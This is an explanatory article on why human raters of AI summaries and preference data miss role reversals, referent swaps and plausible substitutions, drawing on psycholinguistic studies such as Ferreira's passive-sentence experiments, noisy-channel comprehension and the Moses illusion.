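# How human raters miss role reversals and plausible substitutions in AI output

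## Three errors that read smoothly, and what a rater must do to catch them

Raters are people who judge the output of AI systems, usually for pay. Developers use their judgments to train language models, compare them and test software that detects their mistakes. Much of a rater's work is careful reading, which is a poor way to find some mistakes. A sentence can be grammatical, sensible and on topic but name the wrong person as the one who acted. Psycholinguists have shown for over forty years that ordinary readers often miss such errors, even when they know the right answer. If paid raters miss them too, the errors end up in data that developers treat as correct.

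### Two jobs, two labels

In one common task, a rater sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. This choice is a preference label. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical dataset of these labels as a list of triples, each containing the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred response in each pair the higher score. Only the order within a pair matters, so nobody has to decide on an absolute score for an answer. The reward model's scores then guide the language model's training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls this two-stage procedure standard, though some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly. Developers also use comparisons for evaluation. Microsoft AI (2026) used human preference signals in training its model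 MAI-Thinking-1, and human side-by-side comparisons to measure it against competitors.

The rater's other job is to check an output against its source, the document it is supposed to report correctly, and decide whether the source supports it. That verdict is called a faithfulness label, and it may cover a whole summary, a sentence or a phrase. *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, 2024) lists several uses for finding unsupported text: measuring how reliable a model is, warning its users, correcting drafts and improving training. Researchers also rank automatic checkers by how closely they agree with the human labels. Under the rule set out in *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026), one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful, so a rater who misses one wrong name in an otherwise faithful ten-sentence summary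 gets the entire label wrong.

### One source, three ways to get it wrong

Take a source of two sentences:

> In March the auditor warned the bank's chair about the loans. The chair later told the regulator that nothing was wrong.

A role reversal swaps who did something and whom it was done to, within one event. For example, the auditor warns the chair in the source, but the chair warns the auditor in the summary. The event is still the right one, and every word in the summary comes from the source.

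In a referent swap, a name, description or pronoun refers to the wrong one of the people or things already mentioned. For example, a summary might say "The auditor later told the regulator that nothing was wrong" when someone else mentioned earlier did. A pronoun can make the swap harder to notice. If a summary opens with the auditor and continues "who later told the regulator", many readers will think the auditor spoke.

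A plausible substitution replaces a correct word or name with a related one that fits the context. For example, an AI might write that an auditor warned a bank's chief executive when the auditor had warned the chair. Both hold senior positions, so an auditor might well warn either of them.

Putting the same three questions to each version shows where the answers change.

| Version | Who gave the warning? | Who received it? | Who told the regulator? |
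|---|---|---|---|
| Source | auditor | chair | chair |
| Role reversal | **chair** | **auditor** | chair |
| Referent swap | auditor | chair | **auditor** |
| Plausible substitution | auditor | **chief executive** | chair |

AI systems make errors like these unprompted. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an article about a featherweight title fight, in which José Aldo was to defend his belt for the eighth time, against Conor McGregor. The AI summary called it McGregor's eighth defence, which is a referent swap. Zhang and colleagues found a summary sentence about "Resolution 20-0386" where the source had 21-0386, a plausible substitution that human annotators had passed as faithful. Automatic checkers can miss these errors too. In an example from *LongNovel* (2026), a set of novel summaries for testing error detection, a summary gives one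 character another's ability to see the past by touching objects. The model Qwen3-32B gave that summary full marks and called it a perfect match.

Some errors seem to fit more than one definition. Suppose a summary replaces "auditor" with "regulator" and says, "The regulator warned the bank's chair about the loans." This could be a referent swap, because the source mentions the regulator, or a plausible substitution, because a regulator is similar to an auditor. It is not a role reversal, because nobody has traded places within the event. *Annotating and Detecting Fine-grained Factual Errors for Dialogue Summarization* (2023) separates errors made of words from the source from errors made of words that the source does not contain. By the same rule, "regulator" is a referent swap and "chief executive" is a plausible substitution. The choice is a convention, but it matters in practice. A rater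 who searches the source for "chief executive" finds nothing and has a reason to worry, whereas a search for "regulator" finds a match and may reassure the rater.

Swapping two people's roles is sometimes harmless. If the auditor met the chair in the source, a summary in which the chair met the auditor would be correct, because meeting, unlike warning, is mutual.

Published error schemes mostly group these errors differently. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, class both wrong participants and exchanged participants as "entity errors" and put wrong pronouns and other references in a separate class. *LongNovel* puts all of these under one heading. *AMRFact* (2023), which describes a way to generate errors, treats exchanging the doer and the recipient as a separate operation from substituting a name, but classes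 both as entity errors. A count of entity errors therefore rarely shows how many were role reversals. Raters also agree less about the type of an error than about whether there is one. In the study by Pagnoni and colleagues, agreement on whether a sentence was factual reached a kappa of 0.58 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Agreement on the type of error, among sentences that all three annotators had marked as wrong, was 0.39.

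### What can expose an error

At some banks one person is both chair and chief executive. If this bank is one of them, "the auditor warned the chief executive" is true, but the source still does not support it. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, notes that material missing from a source can be accurate. Whether a statement is an error depends on which of three standards the rater applies. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave raters a separate question for each: whether the response is factually incorrect, whatever the request contained; whether it contradicts itself; and whether it misrepresents information in the request.

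World knowledge, which readers can always check a sentence against, does little to help them catch the three errors. Auditors do report to regulators and warn chief executives. A chair warning an auditor is a little odd, since finding trouble in the accounts is the auditor's job, but it could happen. Only someone who knew this particular bank could reject any of the three sentences from memory.

The rest of the output sometimes helps a rater notice an error. If a summary says that the auditor warned the chair about the loans and then told the regulator that nothing was wrong, a reader may notice that the auditor reversed course. Without the sentence about the warning, that clue is gone. In the role reversal, the chair knows about the loans, warns the auditor and later denies everything to the regulator, which is fairly consistent. The plausible substitution is even more consistent and does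 more harm, because if the warning went to the chief executive, the chair may have honestly told the regulator that nothing was wrong.

That leaves the source, where a rater can catch all three errors by comparing the right words. This takes effort, and the rater has to decide to do it. When a prompt comes with no document, a disagreement between two answers can still hint at an error. If one answer has the auditor giving the warning and the other has the chair giving it, at least one is wrong.

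Raters do not always judge each criterion separately. Hosking and colleagues mixed in responses that a model had written for a different request. These responses should score badly for relevance, but they are no more likely than others to be false or to contradict themselves. Raters still marked them down for factual errors and self-contradiction. The researchers suspect that people form an overall impression first, which then influences their score on each criterion. If so, raters would also tend to overrate the accuracy of a fluent, sensible answer that contained a wrong name.

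### Why an ordinary sentence gives no warning

Most raters cannot check every word against the source with equal care, so they rely on odd claims to show them where to look. Whether an error produces an odd claim depends on the source. The table below takes the first event of the example and adds a second possible source, in which the chair did warn the auditor.

| | Output is ordinary: the auditor warned the chair | Output is surprising: the chair warned the auditor |
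|---|---|---|
| **Source is ordinary:** the auditor warned the chair | Correct. Nothing prompts a check, and none is needed. | Wrong. The odd claim prompts a check, which finds the error. |
| **Source is surprising:** the chair warned the auditor | Wrong. Nothing prompts a check. | Correct. The odd claim may prompt a check that finds no error. |

A person who reads only the output can tell which column it belongs to but not which row. The two sentences in the left-hand column are identical, so their wording can't show which one is correct. An error that turns a surprising statement in the source into an ordinary one removes the surprise that would have made a reader check the claim. It also tends to remove the news, since the unexpected part of a document is often the reason for summarising it.

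Raters can also miss errors when the source is ordinary. "The auditor warned the chief executive" is wrong, but both it and the claim it replaces are unremarkable. How surprising a claim is also depends on the reader's background, and a bank examiner would find the chair's warning odder than a student would. A rater who has read the source closely enough to be surprised by it also has an advantage, if the surprise lasts until they reach the matching sentence in the output.

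### Blind spots and other reasons for a miss

A blind spot is a kind of error that attentive readers miss much more often than other errors, even when they have what they need to notice it. Readers also miss errors for other reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

Raters may miss a substitution because they lack information. A rater who does not know that chair and chief executive are separate posts will accept one in place of the other, and so will a rater who never received the source. Giving raters the missing information fixes this problem.

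Careless raters miss easy errors as well as hard ones, and attention checks can catch them. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), which used 124 crowd workers, only 24% of annotators passed. Many had marked correct text as wrong, and the researchers suspect that they did so when they could not quickly find the information in a long source. The raters in the study by Hosking and colleagues were clearly paying attention, since they scored the response to the wrong request below its partner more than 97% of the time. Crowdworkers in the same project still reported fewer factual errors and fewer misrepresentations of the request than the researchers found in a sample they annotated themselves, and the gap widened when the text sounded confident. This fits a blind spot for role reversals and swapped names but does not prove one, because an answer to the wrong request is very easy to spot, checking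 facts is slow, and the study did not count those two errors separately.

Raters can also disagree in good faith about what counts as an error. Ding and colleagues had a source in which the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket and a summary that said he had won the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan would read this as a paraphrase, but other raters might see a claim that the source never makes. About 9% of the sentences in their data needed such outside knowledge. Fewer than 1% had ambiguous wording, but one case they discuss looks just like a referent swap. In the source, Turkey insists that a Russian jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", and the summary has "Syrian airspace". Whether that is an error depends on which country "its" refers to.

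Showing the rater the disputed words beside the matching line of the source can help sort these cases. A rater who sees the error at once had overlooked it, one who needs an explanation lacked knowledge, and one who still accepts the sentence disagrees. But a good explanation can also persuade people to change their judgment. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) found that reviewers settling disputes between human annotators and AI checkers mostly sided with the AI, especially where it had given detailed reasons, and concluded that seeing those reasons can sway the decision. The method also doesn't distinguish a blind spot from carelessness. That requires comparing how often the same raters miss different kinds of error.

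### Counting what raters find

Recall and precision measure how well a rater does. Recall is the share of actual errors that the rater marks, and precision is the share of marked passages that are actual errors. Suppose a batch of summaries contains 20 errors, and a rater marks 10 passages, 8 of which are errors. Recall is 8 out of 20, or 40%, and precision is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Suppose also that half of the 20 errors were wrong dates and half were role reversals, and that the rater found 7 of the dates and 1 of the reversals. Recall is then 70% for dates and 10% for reversals. If the rater was attentive and had the source at hand, a gap like that indicates a blind spot, which can't be seen from the overall recall of 40%.

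Real figures can be more lopsided than these. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, had medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers mark errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. Judged against medical experts' later rulings, the first round of annotators had 87% precision and 21% recall, so most of what they marked was a real error, but they missed about four errors in five.

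Of the two, recall is much harder to measure because it requires a list of all the errors present. Cecil and Freedman built theirs by adjudication, a second review that decides whether a suspected error is real. Reviewers looked mainly at passages where annotators disagreed with each other or with an AI checker, so errors that everyone missed would rarely reach the list, and true recall could be even lower. However, some of the confirmed errors were faulty citations or missing information, which the first annotators had not been told to look for, so the figure may understate how well they found the errors they were asked to find. The researchers also note that their design cannot separate simple slips from true disagreement, so the 21% reflects several of the causes above in unknown proportions.

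## Role reversals: why readers take the likelier agent for the stated one

Psycholinguists who look for comprehension errors write their own test sentences, so they know the right answer to each one. One standard example is "The dog was bitten by the man." Grammatically, it can only mean that the man bit the dog, but a sizeable minority of listeners answer that the dog bit the man.

In these experiments, listeners swap the roles in a correct sentence, whereas in an AI role reversal the text itself has the roles the wrong way round. A rater can miss the AI's error by misreading the source as those listeners misread the sentence about the dog. If the source reads "The auditor was warned by the chair" and the summary has the auditor warning the chair, a rater who swaps the roles in the source will think the two texts agree.

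### Who bit whom

The central experiments are Fernanda Ferreira's, from 2003. People listened to short sentences, then saw the prompt DO-ER or ACTED-ON and replied with the matching noun. Linguists call the doer the agent and the one acted on the patient. English usually puts the agent first, as in "The dog bit the man", and psycholinguists call this the canonical order. Passive sentences put the patient first, as do sentences like "It was the man that the dog bit". Ferreira varied both the order of the nouns and how likely the event was. The table gives approximate accuracy across her three experiments, as Cutter, Paterson and Filik report it in *Online representations of non-canonical sentences are more than good-enough*.

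| | Agent first (canonical) | Patient first (non-canonical) |
|---|---|---|
| **Likely event** | "The dog bit the man": 96% | "The man was bitten by the dog": 86% |
| **Unlikely event** | "The man bit the dog": 96% | "The dog was bitten by the man": 72% |

Guessing between the two nouns would be right half the time, so 72% is a poor score for a seven-word sentence. Listeners also erred in one direction, taking the dog for the biter and the man for the victim.

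Accuracy fell furthest when a sentence had both an unusual word order and an unusual event. People understood "The man bit the dog" as well as the ordinary version, so they weren't simply refusing to believe odd statements. The passive can't explain the errors alone either, because people did much better on passives about likely events.

Ferreira explained this with two shortcuts. With the agent-first shortcut, a listener takes the first noun to be the agent. With the likelier-event shortcut, a listener ignores how the grammar connects the words "dog", "man" and "bite" and settles on the event that is more common in the world. Both shortcuts give the right answer for "The dog bit the man". For "The man bit the dog", the likelier-event shortcut gives the wrong answer, but the agent-first shortcut, which listeners rely on more, gives the right one. For "The man was bitten by the dog", only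 the agent-first shortcut gives the wrong answer. Both fail for "The dog was bitten by the man", so the listener has to use the grammar to understand it correctly.

Even on the hardest sentences most answers were right, so Ferreira assumed that people also carry out a full grammatical analysis, which usually determines their answer. Her experiments did not examine that analysis directly. Simple modelling of her data indicated that she needed both shortcuts, word order and likelihood, to explain the results, and that word order counted for more. This and related work led to the theory of good-enough processing, which holds that readers often settle for a rough interpretation without working out the full meaning of the grammar. In a later version, which Karimi and Ferreira published in 2016, the shortcuts and the grammatical analysis start together, but the shortcuts finish sooner and so have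 an outsized influence on the result.

Christianson, Luke and Ferreira (2010), in *Effects of Plausibility on Structural Priming*, repeated the test on 72 listeners, using the 24 sentences that had caused the most trouble. After "The angler was caught by the fish", the screen showed "Catcher = fish?" and the listener pressed YES or NO. Accuracy was 88% for likely events and 79% for unlikely ones, and 86% for actives and 80% for passives. Both differences appeared in questions about the agent but not in questions about the patient. Ferreira's most striking result, an extra penalty for passives that described unlikely events, was not significant here. The researchers attributed the discrepancies to the change of task, from naming a noun to answering yes or no.

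They also had listeners describe a picture after each question. People tend to reuse a grammatical form they have just heard, so passives should prompt more passives. Passives about likely events had this effect, but more surprisingly, active sentences about unlikely events did too. Someone who heard "The fish caught the angler" may have turned it into a passive, "The fish was caught by the angler", to make sense of the words without changing their order. The picture descriptions would then be evidence of misunderstanding separate from the answers. But the role question came before the picture, so listeners may have reworked the sentence while answering it.

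Chantavarin (2021), in *Examining The Competing Interpretations Hypothesis in the Comprehension of Noncanonical Structures*, a dissertation supervised by Ferreira, tested how plausibility affects the reading of passives. People misread more sentences as the event with the roles swapped became more plausible, but only when it was more plausible than the stated event. The effect disappeared when the two were equally plausible. Many sentences that raters see describe events that are about as plausible with the roles swapped. Either of two companies could sue the other, for example, so general knowledge gives a rater no particular reason to swap them. It gives a stronger reason when a source reports that a patient treated a doctor or that a small supplier bought its largest customer.

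### Misreading as a reasonable guess

Good-enough processing treats the wrong answer as the price of a fast method. Gibson and colleagues proposed a different account in 2013, on which the same answer can be sensible. Speakers make slips, typists drop words and cafés are loud, so what reaches a reader may differ from what the writer meant. On this noisy-channel account, the reader works out which sentence the writer probably intended. *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* gives the rule, which is a form of Bayes' theorem:

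P(intended | perceived) ∝ P(perceived | intended) × P(intended)

The term on the left is the probability that the writer meant a particular sentence, given the sentence the reader perceived. It is proportional to the probability that the intended sentence would turn into the perceived one, multiplied by the probability that anyone would mean the intended sentence in the first place.

Suppose the writer of "The dog was bitten by the man" either meant exactly that or meant "The man was bitten by the dog" and swapped the nouns by accident. As invented numbers for illustration, suppose also that people want to report a dog biting a man 1,000 times as often as the reverse, and that writers swap two nouns once in 10,000 sentences. The literal reading then has a weight of 1 × 1 = 1, rounding the chance of no swap to 1. The swapped reading has a weight of 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1. Dividing 0.1 by the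 total of 1.1 gives a 9% chance that the writer meant the dog to be the biter, so a rational reader should take the sentence literally, though changing either assumed rate would change that probability.

| Setting | How much likelier the ordinary message is | Chance of the slip | Probability that the writer meant the ordinary message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday text | 1,000 times | 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
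| A commoner kind of slip | 1,000 times | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| A text full of odd events | 10 times | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% |

Gibson and colleagues' results fit this reasoning. People are more likely to drop one short word by accident than to swap two nouns, and readers of "The mother gave the candle the daughter" often supplied a missing "to", so that the daughter received the candle. Only about half of the answers followed the literal wording. Readers made fewer such repairs when the experiment contained many implausible sentences. They rarely misread passives like "The girl was kicked by the ball", which need a bigger repair.

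That last result seems hard to reconcile with Ferreira's 72%. Bader and Meng (2025), in *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference*, investigated this in German, where the article *der* marks the subject and *den* the object. A German writer can therefore put the object first, as in "Den Dackel hat der Knochen gegessen", which means that the bone ate the dachshund. Swapping the two articles makes the sentence plausible and also produces the more common subject-first order. A comparable repair to a passive would swap an article with a preposition, which is a less natural slip and produces a rarer word order.

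Bader and Meng tested paid online participants under conditions close to a rater's, with the sentence and the question on the screen together and no time limit. The participants still misread many of the object-first sentences. In one experiment they answered only 53.9% of the questions about these sentences correctly, although the instructions had told them to expect implausible sentences. They made few mistakes with implausible passives, and in a direct comparison did almost as well on them as on plausible ones.

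In another experiment, implausible sentences made up 15% of the material for some participants and 50% for others. The 15% group made more mistakes, on passives and ordinary active sentences as well as object-first ones. Most real documents describe unsurprising events, so a rater who has read forty ordinary sentences reasonably expects another, and is probably more likely to misread an exception than a participant in an experiment where implausible sentences are common.

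Readers notice implausible sentences more often when they are asked to correct errors. Bader and Meng cite work by Ryskin and colleagues (2018), who told participants that some sentences were faulty transcripts and asked them to correct anything the speaker had not intended. Participants corrected nearly every implausible sentence. Bader and Meng also asked for corrections, and their participants corrected about 80% of the implausible passives by swapping the two nouns. The same participants had seldom made that swap in their heads when answering questions about the same kind of sentence. The researchers suggest that people who know they are looking for errors expect the writer to have meant something ordinary. People answering questions in an experiment may assume that the odd sentence is intentional.

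Whether a rater silently repairs an error out of laziness or by rational inference makes little difference to the rating. A listener who repairs a friend's slip has understood what the friend meant, but a rater has no reason to suppose that the model "meant" the correct version of a summary, and repairing it hides an error the rater was paid to find.

### Errors that never reach awareness

Readers silently repair grammar as well as roles. Mirault and colleagues (2018) asked people to judge quickly whether five-word French sentences were grammatical. Some sentences had two neighbouring words swapped, as in the English equivalent "The white was cat big". People misjudged 12–16% of these, compared with about 3% of correct sentences and about 3% of sentences that swapping neighbouring words could not fix, such as "The white was cat slowly".

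Huang and Staub (2021) reviewed this work in *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?* Mind-wandering may account for some misses, but people also overlook these errors when they see one sentence at a time and are told to look for mistakes. Mirault and colleagues proposed that readers take in several words at once and sometimes recognise the second before the first. Huang and Staub doubt this because, if readers processed both words together, the difficulty of the upcoming word should affect how long their eyes rest on the current one, and it generally doesn't. They favour an explanation based on rational inference, as in noisy-channel models.

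Their own eye-tracking work also complicates that explanation. When readers missed an error, they generally neither paused nor glanced back. We might expect a reader who perceives an error and then corrects it to hesitate. If inference is the cause, it must be so quick and automatic that the reader is aware only of the corrected sentence, which would leave a rater with no doubt to report.

Swapping two adjacent words is still a different error from reversing roles. "The white was cat big" is ungrammatical, so a reader can catch the error from the sentence alone, whereas a summary that says the wrong person gave a warning can be perfectly grammatical.

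### While reading, or while answering?

The wrong answers Ferreira's listeners gave do not show that they misunderstood the sentence. They may have understood it but remembered it poorly, and so picked the wrong noun when the prompt appeared. Psycholinguists have debated these two explanations since Bader and Meng argued for faulty retrieval in 2018. Riven had tested a similar idea in *The Metalinguistic Buffer Effect* (2017), that comprehension is good and only people's judgments about language are "good enough". A rater could likewise take the wrong facts from the source, or take the right ones and mix them up when making the comparison.

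Bader and Meng argued that a prompt like DO-ER makes people search their memory of the sentence using poor clues, such as that agents usually come first and that dogs usually bite. Both clues give the wrong answer for "The dog was bitten by the man". To test the idea, they dropped the prompt and asked people to decide quickly whether each sentence was plausible. Anyone who had taken the man to be the victim should have called that sentence plausible, but people were highly accurate on every kind of sentence.

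Cutter and colleagues also removed the judgment. They had 60 younger and 60 older adults read pairs of sentences, pressing a key to see each new phrase. One pair began "It was the king that was executed by the peasant" and continued with either the peasant riding back to the countryside or the king riding back to his castle, which is impossible because the king is dead. Readers who wrongly understood that the king did the executing should stumble over the peasant's journey but not the king's. The researchers compared how people read these continuations with how they read them after "It was the peasant that executed the king", which few people should misread.

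In both age groups, people slowed down by about a tenth of a second at the end of sentences in which the dead king rode home, whichever form of the sentence about his execution they had read first. The data were more than twenty times as likely if the two forms led to the same understanding as if they did not. No comprehension question followed these implausible sentences, so nothing prompted readers to think about roles. This is the best evidence that people reading naturally understand such passives correctly.

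Christianson, Deshaies and colleagues looked for signs of misreading before readers were asked any question. In *Did I read that right?*, they tracked the eyes of 170 people reading sentences such as "The bird that the worm ate yesterday was small." In half of the trials, the computer swapped the two animals once the reader's eyes reached "was", so anyone who looked back read about a worm that the bird ate. This should disrupt readers who had understood the original correctly, but fit the interpretation of those who had already made the bird the eater. If the first reading is always accurate, a change from implausible to plausible should therefore disturb people as much as a change the other way. The team's full report, in 2023, concluded that readers sometimes assign the roles wrongly on the first pass and sometimes fail to correct them when they reread.

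### What brain responses add

Electrodes on the scalp can detect a reader's response to a word within a fraction of a second, well before the reader is asked any question. Researchers have concentrated on two parts of this signal, the N400 and the P600. The N400 is a negative swing about 400 milliseconds after a word, and it is usually larger when the word's meaning fits badly. The P600 is a positive swing at around 600 milliseconds, which researchers usually associate with reworking the structure of a sentence.

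Early studies of sentences with unlikely agents found an unexpected brain response. In one from 2005, described by Christianson, Luke and Ferreira, Kim and Osterhout had people read "The hearty meal was devouring the kids". The verb should have increased the N400, a response to words that don't fit the meaning. Instead it increased the P600, which is associated with grammatical errors, as though readers had accepted the meaning (kids do devour meals) and found the grammar wrong. That suggests a conflict between the likely event and the stated one, but an average over all readers can't show which event each reader settled on.

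In *Event plausibility influences language comprehension in reversal anomalies*, Arkhipova, Vasishth and Rabovsky recorded 159 people reading German sentences one word at a time, including some about a shark that a surfer had attacked. They asked readers who had attacked or who had been the victim, then sorted the recordings by whether the answer was right. When readers had understood that the surfer attacked the shark, the verb produced a larger P600 than in the ordinary version, where the shark attacked the surfer. When readers had reversed the roles, the researchers found no such increase, and the sentence seemed to have passed as an ordinary one about a shark attack. The evidence for the increase was strong, at about 24 to 1. The evidence that it was absent in the misread sentences was only about 3 to 1, which is about the minimum statisticians accept as support for either side.

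Rabovsky, Matsuki and McRae, in *(Mis)interpretations of implausible passive sentences pattern with N400 amplitudes*, found a similar split with passives like "The doctor was treated by the patient". The N400 was larger when people understood the sentence correctly, and as small as for a plausible sentence when they did not. One laboratory found the difference in the P600 and the other in the N400, and researchers still disagree about what each one measures. In both studies, the brain's response during reading was related to the answer the reader gave later, which is hard to explain if every mistake happens after reading.

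Having more time seems to help readers notice role reversals. *Time resolves syntactic-semantic conflict in temporary semantic illusions* examines phrases like "the waitress that the customer served". At a normal pace, "served" does not produce the usual N400 difference between this phrase and the sensible version. A difference appears when the verb is delayed, even if the reader learns nothing new in the meantime. In the preprint's meta-analysis, such delays had a small but consistent benefit. The preprint measured brain responses, not correct answers, so it supports the idea that hurried readers are more likely to miss reversals but does not show how many errors a slower pace would prevent.

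Raters can usually reread the text they are judging. In *The source of misinterpretation effects*, Weiss, Bader and Meng gave 32 German readers the same opportunity. Each person read a sentence, such as one in which a mistake corrected a teacher, and only then learned whether to name the agent or patient or to judge plausibility, with the sentence still on the screen. On the hardest sentences, which were both implausible and object-first, readers who answered correctly had spent longer on the first reading, but reading time did not reliably predict accuracy in general. Readers who answered wrongly did look back, but more often at the wrong part of the sentence. They tended to return to the first noun whether or not it could answer the question.

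Both sides may be right about different sentences. Cutter and colleagues found nothing wrong with how people read English passives, whereas Arkhipova and colleagues chose object-first German clauses because earlier work had found the most mistakes there. Bader and Meng, the main proponents of the retrieval account, also found far more misreading of object-first sentences than of passives in their 2025 experiments. Sorting recordings by answer also has a weakness, because a reader whose attention lapsed might show no P600 and then answer wrongly without having used any shortcut. But a lapse of attention is still a failure during reading. Most likely, people usually read these sentences correctly, sometimes misread them, and make further mistakes when a question forces them to say who did what.

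### The size of the effect depends on the question

The most useful finding for rating is Cutter and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from the whole literature, that the effect of word order is large, small or absent depending on what researchers ask people to do.

| Task | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Name the agent or patient | "DO-ER?" | Large: in Ferreira's experiments, 72% correct for unlikely events with the patient first, against 96% with the agent first |
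| Answer a question about the event | "Did the girl kick something?" | Small: implausible passives misread on an extra 1.8% to 4.1% of trials compared with implausible actives |
| Judge whether the sentence is plausible | "Plausible or not?" | None found |

The wording of a comprehension question can affect accuracy more than the sentence it asks about. In *Processing noncanonical sentences*, Bader and Meng (2023) had German students read statements such as "The king recognised the ambassador despite the mask", with the nouns in the ordinary order. The students were right 89% of the time when asked who had recognised someone, but only 52% of the time, close to chance, when asked whom someone had recognised. In a later experiment, accuracy reached 85% with the simpler question "Who was recognised?" It seems unlikely that people had misunderstood such a plain sentence half the time. Bader and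 Meng suggest that people first match the subject of the question to the sentence, so to answer "Whom did someone recognise?" they have to pair "someone" with the king before they can get to the ambassador, and they often lose track.

No rating form includes a question about the DO-ER, but a rater who checks a summary for faithfulness has to answer a similar one. To check "the auditor warned the chair", the rater has to find the warning in the source and work out who gave it. This relies on the kind of memory for roles that people are worst at. An explicit question about who did what would at least point raters to the right fact, but it could also cause its own retrieval errors, so its wording would need testing.

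A rater can choose the better of two answers without comparing the roles. If neither answer looks odd, the rater may judge only whether each one makes sense. People are good at this, but it does not help them catch a reversal that makes a surprising event ordinary.

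## Plausible substitutions: the Moses illusion and its limits

Most people say "two" when a researcher asks, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" They know that Noah took the animals in the Bible, but they don't notice the wrong name. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, the classic laboratory example of a plausible substitution. It is closer to a rater's situation than Ferreira's experiments on role reversals are, because the sentence itself contains the error.

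### The original experiment

Erickson and Mattson published the first study of the illusion in 1981. Speckmann and Unkelbach describe its method and results in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (2020). Participants answered trivia questions after a warning that some might be distorted and have no answer. Four of the questions contained a substitution like Moses for Noah, and participants answered these as if nothing were wrong 52.3% of the time.

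Someone who has never heard of Noah might also answer "two", so Erickson and Mattson also asked for each fact directly and excluded the answers of people who did not know it. In a second experiment, people judged statements such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark" as true or false, and missed 26.5% of the errors. In a third, the illusion disappeared when the question named Nixon instead of Moses. People were therefore reading the name and checking it in some way, but too loosely to notice that Moses was wrong.

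Researchers usually test what people know after those people have read the wrong name, which can affect their answers. In *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) found that people who had read a question containing a wrong name gave that name 13.8% of the time when later asked for the fact, compared with 2.7% after the correct version of the question. Some of the people whom researchers exclude for ignorance may therefore have known the answer until the question confused them. However, when Speckmann and Unkelbach excluded such people, the share of errors missed fell only from 54% to 52%. The confusion may matter more for rating, since a rater who reads a summary and then tries to recall the source could remember the summary's wrong name as the source's.

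### How Moses gets through

In 1991 Reder and Kusbit found evidence against the idea that people notice Moses but politely answer the question they think the speaker meant. If people did this, they should find it easier to report an error than to overlook it and answer anyway, but they were slower and made more mistakes when reporting errors. Speckmann and Unkelbach later tested the same idea by offering the option "This question can't be answered in this form" with every question. Their 200 online participants still missed more than half of the errors.

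When Reder and Kusbit showed the questions one word at a time, people spent, if anything, longer on the wrong names they missed than on those they caught. This is evidence against another explanation, that people miss the wrong name because they skip over it.

The researchers also tested whether people miss the error because they fail to retrieve the right fact from memory. Participants first studied the facts they would need, such as that Noah took two animals of each kind, and then answered the questions. Studying made their answers faster and more accurate but did not improve their detection of errors. *Moses and the Ark*, a thesis on the illusion (Büttner, 2002), compiles the results. Among people told to ignore small errors, studying raised correct answers from 75% to 96% in one experiment. Among people looking for errors, those who had studied missed 31% and those who had not missed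 35%, in two experiments combined. Even with the fact fresh in their minds, people did not always use it to reject the wrong name. A rater who has just read the source carefully may have the same problem when judging a summary from memory.

That left the comparison between the question and the stored fact. On Reder and Kusbit's partial-match account, it works roughly like this:

1. The words "animals", "each kind" and "Ark" bring to mind the stored story, including the answer, "two".
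2. The reader compares the question with the story, but requires only enough overlap and not an exact match for every word.
3. Moses adds to the overlap because he has a lot in common with Noah. Both are bearded old men from the Bible with a story about water. Nixon has no such connection.
4. If the overlap passes a threshold, the reader accepts the question and answers it.

The threshold for accepting a match can vary with the situation. Kamas and colleagues argue that loose matching is necessary because people seldom encounter a fact in the exact words they learned. They give the example of S., a man famous for his exact memory, who had trouble recognising faces and voices because they kept changing. Raters also need some of this tolerance, or they would reject every paraphrase. Loose matching usually works well but, like good-enough processing, it lets certain errors through.

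### Relatedness, scene and emphasis

Büttner's compilation covers two decades of experiments. The table shows how far several changes affected the share of errors people missed.

| What the researchers varied | Fewer errors missed | More errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| How closely the wrong name is related to the right one | Loosely: 16% | Closely: 29% |
| Whether people had learned to link a loosely related wrong name with the rest of the sentence | No: 17% | Yes: 32% |
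| How well the error fits the scene | Burying survivors of a bicycle crash: 7–27% | Burying survivors of an air crash: 54–74% |
| Which words the grammar emphasises | The wrong name: 9% | Other words: 34% |
| What the instructions stress | Accuracy: 18% | Accuracy and speed equally: 33% |

In 1990, van Oostendorp and de Mul found that people miss a wrong name more often when it is closely related to the right one, as the partial-match account predicts. Van Oostendorp and Kok showed in the same year that a newly learned connection has a similar effect. Their participants missed many more errors after memorising word pairs that each linked the wrong name with something in the sentence. Two people who keep appearing together in a source might become easier to confuse for the same reason, even if they have little else in common.

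Barton and Sanford (1993) tested how fit with the scene affects detection, using the question "When an airplane crashes, where should the survivors be buried?" They put it in a short questionnaire about social issues, so readers had little reason to expect a trick. Depending on the wording, only 26% to 46% noticed the problem, compared with 73% to 93% when the crash involved a bicycle. People expect deaths in an air crash, so a question about burial seems natural and they do not look closely at the word "survivors". Only 23% noticed anything wrong when asked where to bury "the surviving dead", although the phrase contradicts itself. Adding information relevant to the place of burial also reduced detection, from 76% to 49%. A chief executive fits a story about a bank's bad loans as easily as a chair does, so raters may similarly miss the error when a summary names the wrong one.

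People also miss substitutions when the wrong name sounds like the right one. In *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, Shafto and MacKay (2000) asked people questions such as what Louis Armstrong, the jazz musician, said when he first stepped onto the moon. Büttner reports correct response rates of 77% for similar-sounding names and 91% for unrelated ones. In a second experiment, the rate was 70% for names related in meaning and 51% for names related in both meaning and sound. The study did not check what participants knew, so ignorance may explain some of the mistakes. Still, a source that mentions two people with the same surname probably calls for extra care.

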